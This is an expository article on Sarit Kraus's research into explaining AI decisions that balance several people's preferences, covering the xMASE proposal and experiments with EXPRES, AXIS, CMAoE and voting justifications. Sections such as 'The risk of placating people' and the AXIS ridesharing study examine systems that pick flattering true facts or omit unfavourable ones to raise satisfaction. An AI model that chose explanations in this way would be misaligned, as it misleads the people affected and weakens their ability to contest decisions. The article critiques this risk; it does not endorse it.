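# Sarit Kraus on explaining AI decisions in multi-agent environments

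## The 2020 proposal: explaining decisions that balance several people's preferences

Sarit Kraus is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel who studies how agents with their own interests negotiate, work together and otherwise interact. According to Kraus's *Curriculum Vitae*, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave Kraus its Research Excellence Award in 2023, in part for creating the field of automated negotiation.

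In 2020 Kraus and nine co-authors, from Ariel University and three German universities, proposed a new line of research on how an AI system that has to balance several people's wishes should explain its decisions to them. They called it Explainable decisions in Multi-Agent Environments, or xMASE. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2020) sets out the idea in a few pages, written for the AAAI conference's Blue Sky track, which is for research agendas rather than finished results. The paper contains no experiment, and it won the track's best paper award.

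In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on goals or preferences, such as a person, robot, or program. A multi-agent environment is a setting in which a decision affects or coordinates several agents whose preferences may conflict. Examples include assigning teachers to classes and proposing shared taxi rides. By the paper's definition, scheduling jobs on machines does not qualify because it involves a single agent.

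Preferences can be hard or soft constraints. The system must satisfy hard constraints, such as a teacher being unable to work after 2pm, but it may override soft ones, such as a teacher who can start at 8am preferring not to.

### From trust to satisfaction

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that help people see why an AI system produced a given output. A typical method highlights the parts of an image that most influenced how a neural network labelled it. According to Kraus and colleagues, most of this work assumes that the system is a black box, whose inner workings users cannot follow, but that everybody agrees on what it should achieve, such as high accuracy. For example, a doctor and the makers of a diagnostic program both want the right diagnosis. The doctor needs a reason to trust the program, and XAI research has mostly tried to provide one.

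In a multi-agent environment, people can no longer see an agreed goal behind the system's decisions. What a timetabling program maximises, for example, depends on every teacher's preferences, but each teacher knows only his or her own. Kraus and colleagues point out that people need explanations even when the system uses ordinary optimisation that anyone could inspect, because they do not know one another's preferences.

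Some people may also lose out. A correct diagnosis serves both doctor and patient, but a good timetable can still leave one teacher with the 8am class. That teacher may trust the program completely and still be unhappy. The paper therefore proposes that explanations should aim to raise satisfaction, meaning how content people say they are with the decision. Kraus repeated the contrast in the slides for a later talk with the same title, *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, 2023), which list trust as the main goal of XAI and satisfaction as the goal of xMASE.

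An explanation with this aim has to go beyond technical causes and convey what the other agents wanted and how their preferences led to the outcome. It should also take account of fairness, envy (wanting what somebody else received) and the privacy of the people whose preferences it mentions. Because the same explanation may console one person and irritate another, Kraus and colleagues want the system to learn which explanation suits whom, while still protecting the welfare of the whole group.

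The argument depends mostly on the step from "somebody may be unhappy" to "explanations should aim at satisfaction", and in 2020 the evidence for that step came from related fields. The paper cites work by Bradley and Sparks (2009) on how firms explain service failures to customers. It also cites a study by Herlocker and colleagues (2000) in which explanations made people more willing to accept automated recommendations, and one by Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018) on dating sites, where a recommendation has to suit two people. These settings only partly resemble a timetable or a shared ride. The paper also cites Papenmeier and colleagues (2019), who found that adding explanations did not increase the trust that participants reported. From this result, Kraus and colleagues conclude that xMASE would have to include experiments with people, which most designers of explanation algorithms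 never run.

They add a legal motive, the right of explanation that they find in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that such a right exists in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A person facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied. The right still stands in December 2026, but Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that amendments before the European Parliament could give employers and platforms broader grounds for refusing workers' requests for data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February.

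### The shared taxi

The paper's first example is a ride app that suggests to Bob that he share a taxi with Alice. The ride will take 30 minutes and cost Bob $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may upset him. Kraus and colleagues list several things that the app could tell him:

- Alice's destination is on Bob's route and adds only 5 minutes to his trip.
- Alice will pay $30.
- Dropping Bob first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip.
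- Alice teaches at 8am and will be late if the taxi drops Bob first.
- Sharing the taxi saves Bob $10.

All five can be true of the same ride, but they differ in how they appeal to Bob and how much they reveal about Alice. The $10 appeals to his own interest and reveals nothing about her. Her fare addresses envy, since she pays more than he does and gets out earlier, but it tells him what a stranger is paying. The 15 minutes let him compare his small delay with her larger one. The 8am class probably appeals most to his sympathy, but it also reveals the most: her occupation, her hours and, once he has seen where she gets out, perhaps her workplace.

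A sixth possibility is to give information about taxi availability rather than about either passenger. Suppose Bob believes there are plenty of taxis at 8am, but the app has data showing very few. Telling him this reveals nothing private about Alice and corrects the mistaken belief that made the offer look poor.

With two passengers, a designer can still write out the options by hand. As the number of agents grows, so does the number of facts that contributed to the decision but are irrelevant to a particular person's complaint. Kraus and colleagues list the need to filter out those facts as one reason xMASE is harder than XAI.

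### The timetable

The second example adds constraints. Alice and Bob each have to teach for four hours in the same classroom on the same day, but not at the same time. Alice can teach from 8am to 2pm and prefers 10am to 2pm. Bob can teach from 9am to 4pm and prefers 10am to 3pm. The program gives Alice 8am to noon and Bob noon to 4pm.

| Hours | Alice | Bob | Published timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
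| 8–9am | can, but would rather not | cannot | Alice |
| 9–10am | can, but would rather not | can, but would rather not | Alice |
| 10am–2pm | prefers | prefers | Alice until noon, then Bob |
| 2–3pm | cannot | prefers | Bob |
| 3–4pm | cannot | can, but would rather not | Bob |

Kraus and colleagues use the case to ask whether the program should tell Bob that he has to teach from 3pm to 4pm because Alice cannot, and whether the answer changes if the two are friends, or if they are both new to the school and have never met. They also ask whether a coloured chart of everyone's hours would do instead. A chart that showed both teachers' hours in full would reveal more than any of the sentences, because each teacher could see all of the other's limits and preferences.

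When an explanation would contain other people's protected data, European law requires the organisation that holds the data to hand them to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the EU. This may suit a dispute over a credit score, but it is far too slow for a school timetable, so in practice the program's designer has to resolve such conflicts in advance.

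Kraus and colleagues do not analyze how much choice the program had, but working through their example shows that the published timetable has two different reasons behind it. One is that hard constraints dictate some of the assignments. The teachers need eight hours between them, and only the eight hours from 8am to 4pm are open to either of them, so the timetable has to fill every one. Bob cannot teach at 8am, so Alice must. Alice cannot teach after 2pm, so Bob must take both hours from 2pm to 4pm, including the last one, which he does not want.

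Five hours remain, from 9am to 2pm. Alice needs three of them and Bob needs two, which allows ten different timetables in whole hours. Both teachers like the four hours from 10am onwards, and neither likes 9am to 10am. Every timetable therefore has three unwanted hours: Alice's at 8am, Bob's at 3pm, and the one at 9am, which can go to either. Alice has the 9am hour in six of the timetables, which gives her two unwanted hours and Bob one. Bob has it in the other four, which gives him two and Alice one. The stated preferences don't determine which is fairer. The program could give each teacher an hour and a half of unwanted time only by splitting the 9am hour at 9.30.

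An honest explanation would tell Alice that she teaches at 8am because Bob cannot, and at 9am because somebody had to and the program assigned the hour to her. There may be a good reason for that second assignment, because giving Bob the 9am hour would stretch his four hours of teaching across a seven-hour day. If the school requires each teacher to work one unbroken block, the published timetable is the only one possible, since Alice's block has to start at 8am and Bob's has to end at 4pm. Kraus and colleagues include no such rule in their example. The explanation would have to tell Alice whether the rule exists, because that determines whether her second unwanted hour was a necessity or a judgement about fairness.

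### Choosing among true explanations

Kraus and colleagues propose that a system produce explanations automatically by first generating several candidates and then picking the one that best suits the user and the situation.

The first stage depends on the kind of system that made the decision. If it was a neural network, existing XAI methods can pick out the features that mattered most. The explanation program then keeps the features that concern the particular user, adds the relevant preferences of other agents and any applicable statement about fairness, and forms candidate explanations from different subsets of this material. If it was a scheduling tool, the program starts from the list of constraints that led to the schedule. It has to find the relevant ones and put other people's preferences in general terms, such as "Another teacher is not available then" instead of a statement about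 Alice.

In the second stage, a model of the user, perhaps another neural network, estimates how much each candidate would change that user's satisfaction. The system then sends the highest-rated candidate as a text message. The number of candidates rises quickly with the number of statements, and the five about the taxi already yield 31 combinations, even without varying the wording.

Everything then depends on the model of the user, which Kraus and her coauthors expected to be the hardest part. In 2020 they could find no study that had collected people's preferences among explanations in order to improve satisfaction. Such data do not carry over easily from one case to another, because the effect of an explanation depends on the decision, the other agents, the surroundings and what the user already believes. "This shared ride will save you $10" may be a good explanation for one ride, but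 it does not fit a ride that saves time and no money. "There is no private taxi available in your area now" helps only if it is true and Bob does not know it. Researchers therefore have to collect ratings together with the full context of each decision. They can ask people to imagine invented decisions, which is cheap, or use simulations or real services, which is much harder.

Researchers must also ask people to rate the decision itself, with different explanations and with none. A model can learn from how much people say they like an explanation, but Kraus and colleagues warn that such a model will not find the explanations that raise satisfaction with the decision, which is the aim of xMASE. Alice may think her explanation clear and courteous and still resent the timetable as much as before. The paper cites one piece of evidence that the effort is worthwhile. In a study of ridesharing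 without explanations, Levinger, Azaria and Hazon (2018) found that an accurate model of human satisfaction raised passengers' satisfaction more than a better optimisation algorithm did.

A dialogue might make it easier to choose what to tell Bob. If he can ask questions and object, the system doesn't have to guess in one attempt what bothers him. Kraus and colleagues suggest treating the exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's beliefs. After each reply, the system would update its estimate of Bob's beliefs and his feelings about the ride, predict how each possible statement would change them, and choose the next statement accordingly. They write that nobody had yet built such an interactive system, even for ordinary XAI.

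### The risk of placating people

A system that chooses explanations by how satisfied it predicts people will be may end up placating them, because this ranking does not favour informative explanations over soothing ones. If a well-chosen message calms people as effectively as a fairer timetable and costs less, an employer can leave the timetable unchanged. The dialogue model's origin adds to this concern, since it comes from a 2016 paper by Rosenfeld and Kraus on an artificial agent for persuading people.

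Kraus and colleagues have a partial reply. When discussing Bob's taxi, they add in brackets "assuming we provide only true explanations", and their list of open research questions includes the truthfulness of explanations and the ethics of concealing some information. The assumption rules out lies, but it still lets the second stage select which true explanations to give. "Bob cannot teach before 9am" is true, and it may well satisfy Alice because it makes her early start look unavoidable. But it explains only one of her two unwanted hours. If nobody tells her that Bob could have taken the other, she will not think to ask for that change.

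The paper's concern with long-term satisfaction offers some protection against misleading omissions. Alice and Bob work in the same school and may compare the explanations they receive, and a teacher who discovers one convenient omission will trust the next explanation less. A system that had to keep the same people satisfied for years would have to account for that loss of trust. Kraus and colleagues say that explanations should take the long term into account, but not how. The protection is also weak in a taxi, where the passengers may never meet again.

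Explanations have a different main purpose in EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. An explanation can serve that purpose very well even if it makes the person reading it angrier.

Still, the same explanation often serves both purposes. When Bob learns that taxis are scarce at 8am, he is better informed and probably more content as a result. The proposal seems soundest when a person is unhappy because they lack a fact or believe something false, and most doubtful when they have correctly noticed a bad deal. Only experiments could show how often explanations please people by informing them, and Kraus and others began publishing such experiments in 2022.

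## Experiments on schedules, allocations and shared rides

When J.P. Morgan's staff began returning to the office during the COVID-19 pandemic, the bank had fewer desks than people and used a scheduling tool to assign office days. The tool could not give everybody the days they wanted, so Kraus and four researchers at the bank built a program called EXPRES to explain why to employees. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca et al., 2022) describes how EXPRES works and what employees thought of its explanations.

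### Why Edith has no desk on Thursday

The bank ranks its employees' preferences by type. A minimum number of office days per week comes first, then days with important meetings, then days shared with a working group, and last a preferred weekday. The scheduling tool satisfies as many preferences of the first type as it can, then as many of the second as the remaining schedules allow, and so on.

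In the paper's example, eight employees compete for five desks, and Edith does not get one on Thursday, her preferred day. EXPRES looks for a reason why each of the five people with desks that day got one. A reason is a preference that the person's desk helped satisfy and that ranks at least as high as Edith's. George's desk, for instance, helps him reach his minimum number of days.

Several reasons often fit the same desk. EXPRES chooses among them by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible reason has its own unknown, which is 1 if the explanation uses that reason and 0 if it doesn't. Every desk must get exactly one reason, and the solver minimises the sum of the chosen reasons' ranks, where rank 1 is the most important type. Edith's best explanation uses three minimum-day preferences, one meeting and one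 working group, so its ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. Alice's working group could also account for her desk, but using it instead of her meeting would raise the total to 9.

So EXPRES cites the highest-ranked justification available for each desk, which is not necessarily the one that decided the outcome. In simulated teams of ten, the solver found an average of 44.5 valid explanations for each unmet preferred day. EXPRES uses the company's ranking to choose among them, whereas Kraus and her co-authors had proposed in 2020 to use a model of the user.

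EXPRES then uses templates to turn the reasons into a sentence, grouping them by type and removing the names. Edith reads that the five desks went to people with more important preferences: three because of their minimum days, one because of meetings and one because of a working group. Removing names protects people less in a team of eight, where anyone can find out who came in on Thursday. The template also wrongly labels all the other preferences "more important" even when one of them is a colleague's preferred day, which ranks equally with Edith's own.

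Pozanco and colleagues first asked ten managers and assistants, all of whom had used the tool to make schedules, to explain Edith's case and a similar one from a team of 20. They took more than three minutes on average to explain each case, while EXPRES took less than a second. None of the ten gave a valid reason for every desk.

The team then showed both cases to 28 employees whose own schedules came from the tool. Each employee imagined being the disappointed person and picked the three most satisfying of six explanations. EXPRES had generated three of these, and the managers and assistants had written the other three. The EXPRES explanations received 55 of the 84 choices in Edith's case and 51 in the larger team's. In both cases, employees most often chose the explanation with the best score, which 22 of the 28 picked in the first case and 23 in the second.

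The comparison was a fairly easy test for EXPRES. The researchers had picked the best human answers by vote but showed them as typed in a chat window, so one answer to Edith read that she "hadnt requesred" the date. The participants had just read the bank's order of priorities, which the EXPRES sentences repeat, and they saw only one person's schedule, so they could not check whether any of the reasons was true. The most popular human answer in Edith's case, that too many people had asked for Thursday, was also the vaguest. Seventeen employees chose it, more than chose the weakest of the three EXPRES explanations.

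More importantly, the employees rated the explanations, not the schedules. Pozanco and colleagues left for later the question of whether explanations make people happier with the schedule itself, which is the aim of xMASE.

### Choosing what to tell a passenger

In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) did ask about the decision itself. Hazon and Azaria also co-authored the 2020 proposal, and the three describe their study as one of the first instances of xMASE. Their program, AXIS, picks facts that compare a shared ride with a private taxi or public transport. They asked people to play representatives of a ride service and choose the facts they thought would please the customer, then trained a neural network to make similar choices for new rides.

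In theory, such selection should not work on a rational passenger. If a company reveals the price of an alternative only when it is high, the passenger takes silence to mean a low price and guesses the average of the prices the company would hide. The company then does better to reveal every price above that average, which lowers the average of the prices still hidden. The same reasoning repeats until only the lowest possible price is left. Zar and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the company discloses every price, except perhaps the lowest possible one.

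In one experiment, 156 participants rated imaginary rides from 1 to 7 after reading either the facts AXIS selected or the full times and prices of the alternatives. They were more satisfied after reading AXIS's selection. In another experiment, with 274 participants, AXIS's selection also led to higher satisfaction than a random choice of facts. Both differences were statistically significant.

One of the rides took 13 minutes and cost $7.53. A private taxi would have taken 12 minutes and cost $13.83, while public transport would have taken 26 minutes and cost $2.50. AXIS showed passengers a message saying that they had saved $6.30 over the taxi, which would have cost 83% more, and 4 minutes over public transport, although the figures imply 13. The message did not mention that public transport would have cost a third as much as the ride.

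This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that choosing which true facts to show people can raise their satisfaction with a decision. People were also more satisfied when they knew less. Zar and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach a form of persuasive technology. They also say that AXIS does not explain the system's output, because its facts are about the alternatives, not how the system assigned passengers to cars.

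### What would be lost if Alice got her way

Kraus and the J.P. Morgan group returned to the question in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023). Their method, CMAoE, explains decisions that one central program makes for everybody. It works out what would be lost by changing a decision. When a dissatisfied person asks why solution S does not have some property P, CMAoE adds P as a hard constraint, solves the problem again, and reports the difference between the old and new solutions.

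The running example is a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about what to pack when space is short. Several people share a storage room, and each gives every item a utility, a number for how much they want to store it. The program chooses the set of items that fits and has the highest total utility. It leaves out Alice's bed, which has a utility of 2, and she asks why.

CMAoE requires the new solution to include Alice's bed. Without a further condition, the solver might rearrange the whole room, and the explanation would be long and hard to relate to the actual decision. The method therefore also penalises changes and maximises

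α × (total utility) − β × (number of changes),

where a change is any item that goes in or comes out. The weights α and β set the balance. If α is much larger, the new solution is as good as possible given Alice's demand, and if β is much larger, it stays as close as possible to the original. Suppose that the best way to make room is to remove Bob's bed, which has a utility of 4. If the old total was U, the new one is U − 4 + 2 = U − 2, and there are two changes, so the quantity comes to α(U − 2) − 2β. Granting Alice's wish would cost the group 2 units of utility.

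CMAoE can give an abstract explanation, which includes only the loss in overall quality, or a full one, which lists who would gain or lose which item. Unlike EXPRES, it needs no ranking of preferences. It works for any problem that a designer can write as a mixed-integer program. The time needed to produce an explanation is usually within a factor of ten of the time needed to solve the original problem.

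The answer assumes the objective is right. Alice learns that her bed would lower total utility, but she may think the program should maximise something else, such as the share of the person who gets least. The running example includes such a term, the number of items stored by whoever has the fewest, but the researchers dropped it from the version they tested.

### Did people mind less?

In the first experiment, 207 computer science students each imagined being a person in two or three invented situations from four domains: the storage room, dividing up tasks, seating guests at a wedding and planning routes for vehicles. Zehtabi and colleagues deliberately made the outcomes bad. The students rated their satisfaction with the outcome and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, read a message, and rated both again.

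In the storage room, the student was Tal, who had asked to store a bed with a utility of 4 but got space only for a computer and a fan. One group read a placebo explanation, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". A second group read the abstract explanation, "Total utility would decrease". A third group was told that total utility would decrease by 13 and saw a table of the seven items that would have to be removed to make room for the bed. The items belonged to five people, including Tal, and together took up exactly as much space as the bed.

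| Mean satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | Before, all groups | After placebo | After abstract explanation | After full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage room (knapsack) | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Task allocation | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

The desire to complain moved in the opposite direction, falling in the storage room from 4.32 to 2.97 with the full explanation but only to 4.11 with the placebo. The pattern was similar elsewhere, although in task allocation the difference between the messages narrowly missed statistical significance in the overall test.

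This experiment is better than most because it used an apology as a placebo. If people simply liked getting a reply, the apology would have helped too, and it hardly did. But some students may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, since they answered the same questions before and after the message, and only the real explanations gave them an excuse to change their answers.

Even after a full explanation, no group's average reached 3, the neutral point of the scale. Zehtabi and colleagues accept this, since the outcome was as bad as before. The students also had nothing at stake. Someone actually in Tal's position would still have to find somewhere to put the bed, and a table might do less to reconcile them to the outcome.

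The abstract explanation, "Total utility would decrease", gave the students little new information except what the program was maximising, because they had already read that the allocation was optimal. Yet its advantage over the placebo was about half that of the full explanation in the storage room, and at least as large in task allocation. Some of the gain in satisfaction seems to come from being given a reason, whether or not it is informative.

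### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

The second experiment compared CMAoE's full explanations with counterfactual ones, which tell people what changes to their inputs would have produced the result they wanted. Zehtabi and colleagues generated the counterfactual explanations with a method that Korikov and Beck published in 2021. The comparison covered only the storage room and the wedding, because the method could not handle task allocation and its explanations for vehicle routes would have involved changing the distances on the map. The participants were 40 computer science students and graduates.

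In the storage room, satisfaction rose from 1.37 to 2.68 with the contrastive explanation and to 2.19 with the counterfactual one. The desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 and 3.81, respectively. Only the difference in the desire to complain was statistically significant. According to the main text, the experiment confirmed the hypothesis about satisfaction, but the appendix reports a p-value of 0.2, which is far too weak a result to confirm it with groups of about 20.

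In the wedding scenario, neither kind of explanation raised satisfaction, which went from 3.23 to 3.09 with the contrastive explanation and to 3.00 with the counterfactual one. This may be because the guests started out much more satisfied than those in the first experiment, who started at 1.14. The desire to complain fell from 3.27 to about 2.6 with both explanations. People may decide that a complaint is pointless or unfair even if they don't like their table any better.

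The experiment did not test one reason to prefer contrastive explanations in these settings. In the storage room, a person's inputs are the utilities they report, so a counterfactual explanation may in effect show Tal how much to exaggerate next time. If everyone exaggerates, the reported utilities become useless. By contrast, telling a rejected loan applicant "you would have needed a higher income" is harmless and perhaps even helpful.

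### How much to tell, and about whom

Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that people prefer more detailed explanations. When the students rated the explanations themselves, the full version scored higher than the abstract one in all four domains, but the difference was significant only for wedding seating and vehicle routes. The team suggests that the other two problems were simple enough for a short explanation.

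In a 2025 user study of distributed constraint optimisation, in which each person's software agent helps to work out a joint solution, such as a timetable of meetings, without a central program, participants preferred shorter explanations to longer ones. I don't think this contradicts the findings of Zehtabi and colleagues, who varied how much an explanation revealed and never compared two full explanations of different lengths. Their four-word abstract explanation also did better than their seven-word placebo. People may well want the actual reasons, stated briefly. CMAoE's designers penalised changes for the same reason, fearing that long explanations would frustrate users.

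But detailed explanations can reveal other people's private information. The full explanation told Tal by name what four others had stored and how much they valued it, including that Ziv's fridge and table were worth 8. Zehtabi and colleagues left privacy for future work. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) has the same problem. It explains staff shifts in a similar way, by imposing the requested change and listing the policies it would break, so anyone who asks why Howard did not get a certain day shift may learn that Yanni prefers to work days. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) uses formal logic to argue that the conflict between explanation and privacy is inherent, because to know why something happened, a person has to observe enough to tell its possible causes apart, and those causes may include what others want to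 keep private.

In *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh (2023) describe a program that picks the explanation with the fewest facts the reader has no right to see. In their experiment, 60 people recruited online imagined being employees whose wishes a shift schedule had not met. They chose between an explanation that gave a colleague's name and private constraint and one that gave only a rule known to everybody. About 83% chose the public rule, and 88% of all participants said that explanations should contain only public information.

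Yet only 54% of those who chose the public rule were satisfied with it. This is not surprising, because a rule such as "no two employees can have the same shift on the same day" explains why somebody had to miss out, but not why this person did. Vasileiou and colleagues had also told participants which facts were private, whereas the students in Tal's position received no such reminder and had no private alternative to choose.

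A designer could compromise, as EXPRES does, by keeping the numbers and dropping the names. Tal would read that storing the bed means removing Tal's own two items and five more, worth 15 in total, that belong to four other people. This explanation includes nearly everything in the full table except who wanted what, but none of these experiments tested whether people find it as satisfying.

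## Experiments on group choices, and why explanations change attitudes

For the storage rooms and wedding tables, an explanation could cite a stated measure of quality, either total utility or friendship, but elections often have no such measure. Several sensible ways of counting the same ballots can elect different candidates, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more candidates satisfies all of a short list of basic fairness conditions. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, studied how explanations affect people on the losing side of a vote.

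Their 465 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three cereal brands. The researchers picked unfamiliar brands from a distant country so that nobody would have a favourite, then gave each participant a ranking to adopt. To make participants care about the ranking, they paid the smallest bonus if its last choice won, twice as much for the second choice and four times as much for the first, although the first choice never won.

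Participants saw a table of all 29 votes and then learned the winner. One group got no explanation. The second group got three crowdsourced reasons. For each election, 15 workers had written reasons and 20 others had picked the most convincing. The third group got up to three reasons from an algorithm, which needs no more human help after someone lists the features that make a winner look deserving.

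### Two winners from the same ballots

In one set of ballots, 1 voter ranks the candidates ABC, 4 rank them ACB, 7 BAC, 6 BCA, 7 CAB and 4 CBA. (The paper lists only the six numbers here, but matching them to the rankings in this order reproduces the features it reports for each winner.) The algorithm uses six features, each taken from a voting rule or a criterion for judging voting rules.

| Feature | A | B | C | Best |
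|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 5 | 13 | 11 | B |
| Bucklin score (first and second places together, as nobody has a majority of first places) | 19 | 18 | 21 | C |
| Borda points (2 for a first place, 1 for a second) | 24 | 31 | 32 | C |
| Head-to-head wins | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Last places (fewer is better) | 10 | 11 | 8 | C |
| Most votes against in any head-to-head contest (fewer is better) | 17 | 15 | 14 | C |

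The algorithm starts from the declared winner and drops every feature on which another candidate does better. It scores each remaining feature by adding the winner's leads over the two rivals and dividing the sum by the feature's maximum value. Then it shows the three features with the highest scores.

If C has won, first places are no longer an argument for the winner. C has 3 fewer last places than B and 2 fewer than A, which gives a score of 5/29, or about 0.17. The Bucklin score also gives 5/29, while Borda points give 9/58 (0.16) and votes against give 4/29 (0.14). The paper does not specify how it scores head-to-head contests, but counting wins gives 3/2, and the top three arguments then match those it reports: head-to-head wins, the Bucklin score and last places. With this method, any candidate who beats both rivals scores 3/2, however narrow the wins. C beat B by 15 votes to 14, so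 the algorithm's leading argument for C depends on a single vote.

If B has won, only first places survive, and B's supporters get a single reason.

The researchers used these ballots for two of their six elections, declaring B the winner in one and C in the other. The algorithm found true reasons both times. It could not have defended A, who leads on nothing, so it does exclude some bad outcomes. But it cannot settle the choice between B and C, which is the choice voters would argue about. Participants also could not learn from its reasons why B or C had won, since the researchers had chosen the winners by hand and disclosed no voting rule. The crowd was even less careful, and one of its three reasons for C concerned first places, on which C came second.

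In *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, a survey of the wider field, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus call such a message a justification because it shows that an outcome respects accepted norms. They reserve "explanation" for the reasons behind what a system did. Mechanism design is the study of rules that turn self-interested people's private preferences into a joint outcome. Most research on explaining such outcomes has dealt with justification.

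An example from the survey shows that a division of rent can be free of envy and still be unfair. Three housemates owe $3 in rent, and each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Suppose each gets the room he or she values, but the first pays the whole $3 and the others live free. Nobody is envious, because the first housemate gains nothing from this deal but would also gain nothing from a free room he or she considers worthless. Charging everyone $1 also leaves nobody envious, and is plainly fairer. A program could truthfully tell the first housemate that either division is free of envy. The survey describes a better approach by Gal and colleagues, who choose the envy-free division that does most for the worst-off person and show people how it compares with another envy-free one. In this case, the comparison would show that the first division is less fair.

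### Satisfaction and acceptance

The voting study measured participants' satisfaction and acceptance, each on a scale of 1 to 5. It asked how satisfied they were with the selection mechanism producing this winner, given the data, and whether they thought the winner was rightfully elected.

With the six elections combined, both kinds of explanation significantly raised both averages. They closed 13% to 22% of the gap between the average without an explanation and a perfect 5. An average of 3, for example, would rise by 0.26 to 0.44. Explanations helped more when the participant's last choice had won than when their second choice had.

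The effect also depended on the election. In the two elections where the winner led only in first-place votes, explanations did not raise satisfaction and only slightly raised acceptance. They helped in the other four, most of all in the two where another candidate had the most first-place votes. Suryanarayana and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since most people know the rule that the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, and a winner who meets it needs little justification. First-place votes are also easy to count from the table, whereas few people would work out Borda points or head-to-head results unprompted.

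Explanations sometimes affected satisfaction and acceptance differently. When C won on the ballots above, the algorithm's reasons led to higher acceptance but lower satisfaction than the crowd's reasons did. The researchers conclude that designers must decide which of the two they want to raise. The advice is sensible, but this result could be due to chance, since each combination of election and explanation had only about 26 participants.

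Participants who doubted the result could name another candidate who should have won. Those who had read the algorithm's reasons were significantly less likely to name one than those who had read the crowd's reasons or no reasons. The study presents this as a success for the algorithm, but it is an uncomfortable one because the ballots above offer a respectable case for both B and C. An explanation that leaves fewer people able to see the other case makes them more accepting, but it may not improve their judgement.

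The satisfaction question also falls short of what the 2020 proposal called for. It covered the mechanism and the data as well as the decision, which makes it similar to the question about acceptance. The researchers also asked participants how they felt about missing their first choice and the full bonus, but used the answers only as an attention check and excluded anyone who claimed to be satisfied. If an explanation consoled some people for losing, this check may have removed them.

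There was no placebo group either, so some of the gain may come from receiving any message at all, although an empty apology did little in the storage-room experiment.

### Deriving an outcome from principles

Boixel and Endriss (2020) set a higher standard in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. They justify an outcome with a set of general principles, which social choice theorists call axioms, and a series of steps showing that every voting rule that obeys those axioms must choose that outcome.

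In one of their examples, two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, and a third ranks them c, b, a. The program can justify a victory for a as follows:

1. If only one person votes, that person's favourite should win. So if the first voter were alone, a would win.
2. If every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the candidates should tie. The second and third voters have opposite rankings, so between them all three candidates tie.
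3. If two separate groups would choose overlapping sets of winners, the combined group should choose the overlap. The overlap between {a} and {a, b, c} is a.

To find such an argument, the program adds the assumption "a is not the only winner" to everything the principles imply about particular elections. It then searches for a set of these statements that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were removed. The explanation is that set without the added assumption.

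Boixel and Endriss prove that the same principles can never justify two different outcomes for the same votes. They require that at least one voting rule satisfy all the principles, and that rule would otherwise have to choose both outcomes. Different principles can still justify different outcomes. Under the Condorcet principle, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival should be the only winner, which justifies electing C in a single step on the 29 ballots above. Any justification for B must therefore leave that principle out. Voters can see which principles the case for B uses and argue about whether to accept them, but they can't see that disagreement over principles if they are told only that "B has the most first places".

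The feature-based method can support the claim that the winner is the best on certain counts. Boixel and Endriss can make the stronger claim that the winner had to win if certain principles hold, but this too may leave out how the decision came about. In one of their scenarios, a committee defends an election result with principles it hopes everybody will find convincing, even if these are not the ones behind the rule in its statutes, so it can still choose which principles to cite. In another, a group gives up that freedom by ranking its principles before any vote and then adopting whatever outcome the best-ranked set can justify, which makes the justification the real reason for the decision.

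Rival justifications may be rarer in practice than the theory allows. Boixel and Endriss used a program to examine all 216 ways three voters can rank three candidates, applying seven well-known principles. In 204 of them, a majority preferred one candidate to each of the others, and the program could not justify any other single winner. In the other 12, which are perfectly symmetrical, it could justify only a three-way tie. Although these elections are tiny, the program took between 5 and 30 minutes to find all the justifications for one outcome. Suryanarayana and colleagues describe later programs that search faster and set out the steps more readably.

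Boixel and Endriss did not test their justifications on people, who may find an argument about imaginary one-voter elections harder to follow than a count of first places. The survey describes one encouraging experiment, by Nizri and colleagues, on dividing a joint payoff. They used the Shapley value, a formula that rewards people for what they contribute and satisfies a standard list of fairness principles. Their program split each problem into simpler ones, explained the shares in each, and relied on the principle that these add up to the shares in the original problem. Its explanations convinced participants that the division was fair.

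### Why talk should change anything

An automated mediator has to persuade people because it cannot impose an outcome. In the slides for the 2023 lecture, Kraus and colleagues report a study in which a mediator proposed agreements to 57 participants. The participants were negotiating over where a bus should pick them up or how to divide an inheritance. Both short and detailed explanations made people significantly more likely to accept the proposal and less likely to make a counteroffer, though a person might accept a deal without thinking the mediator had chosen well. The most effective explanation varied with the person and the scenario, as the 2020 proposal had predicted.

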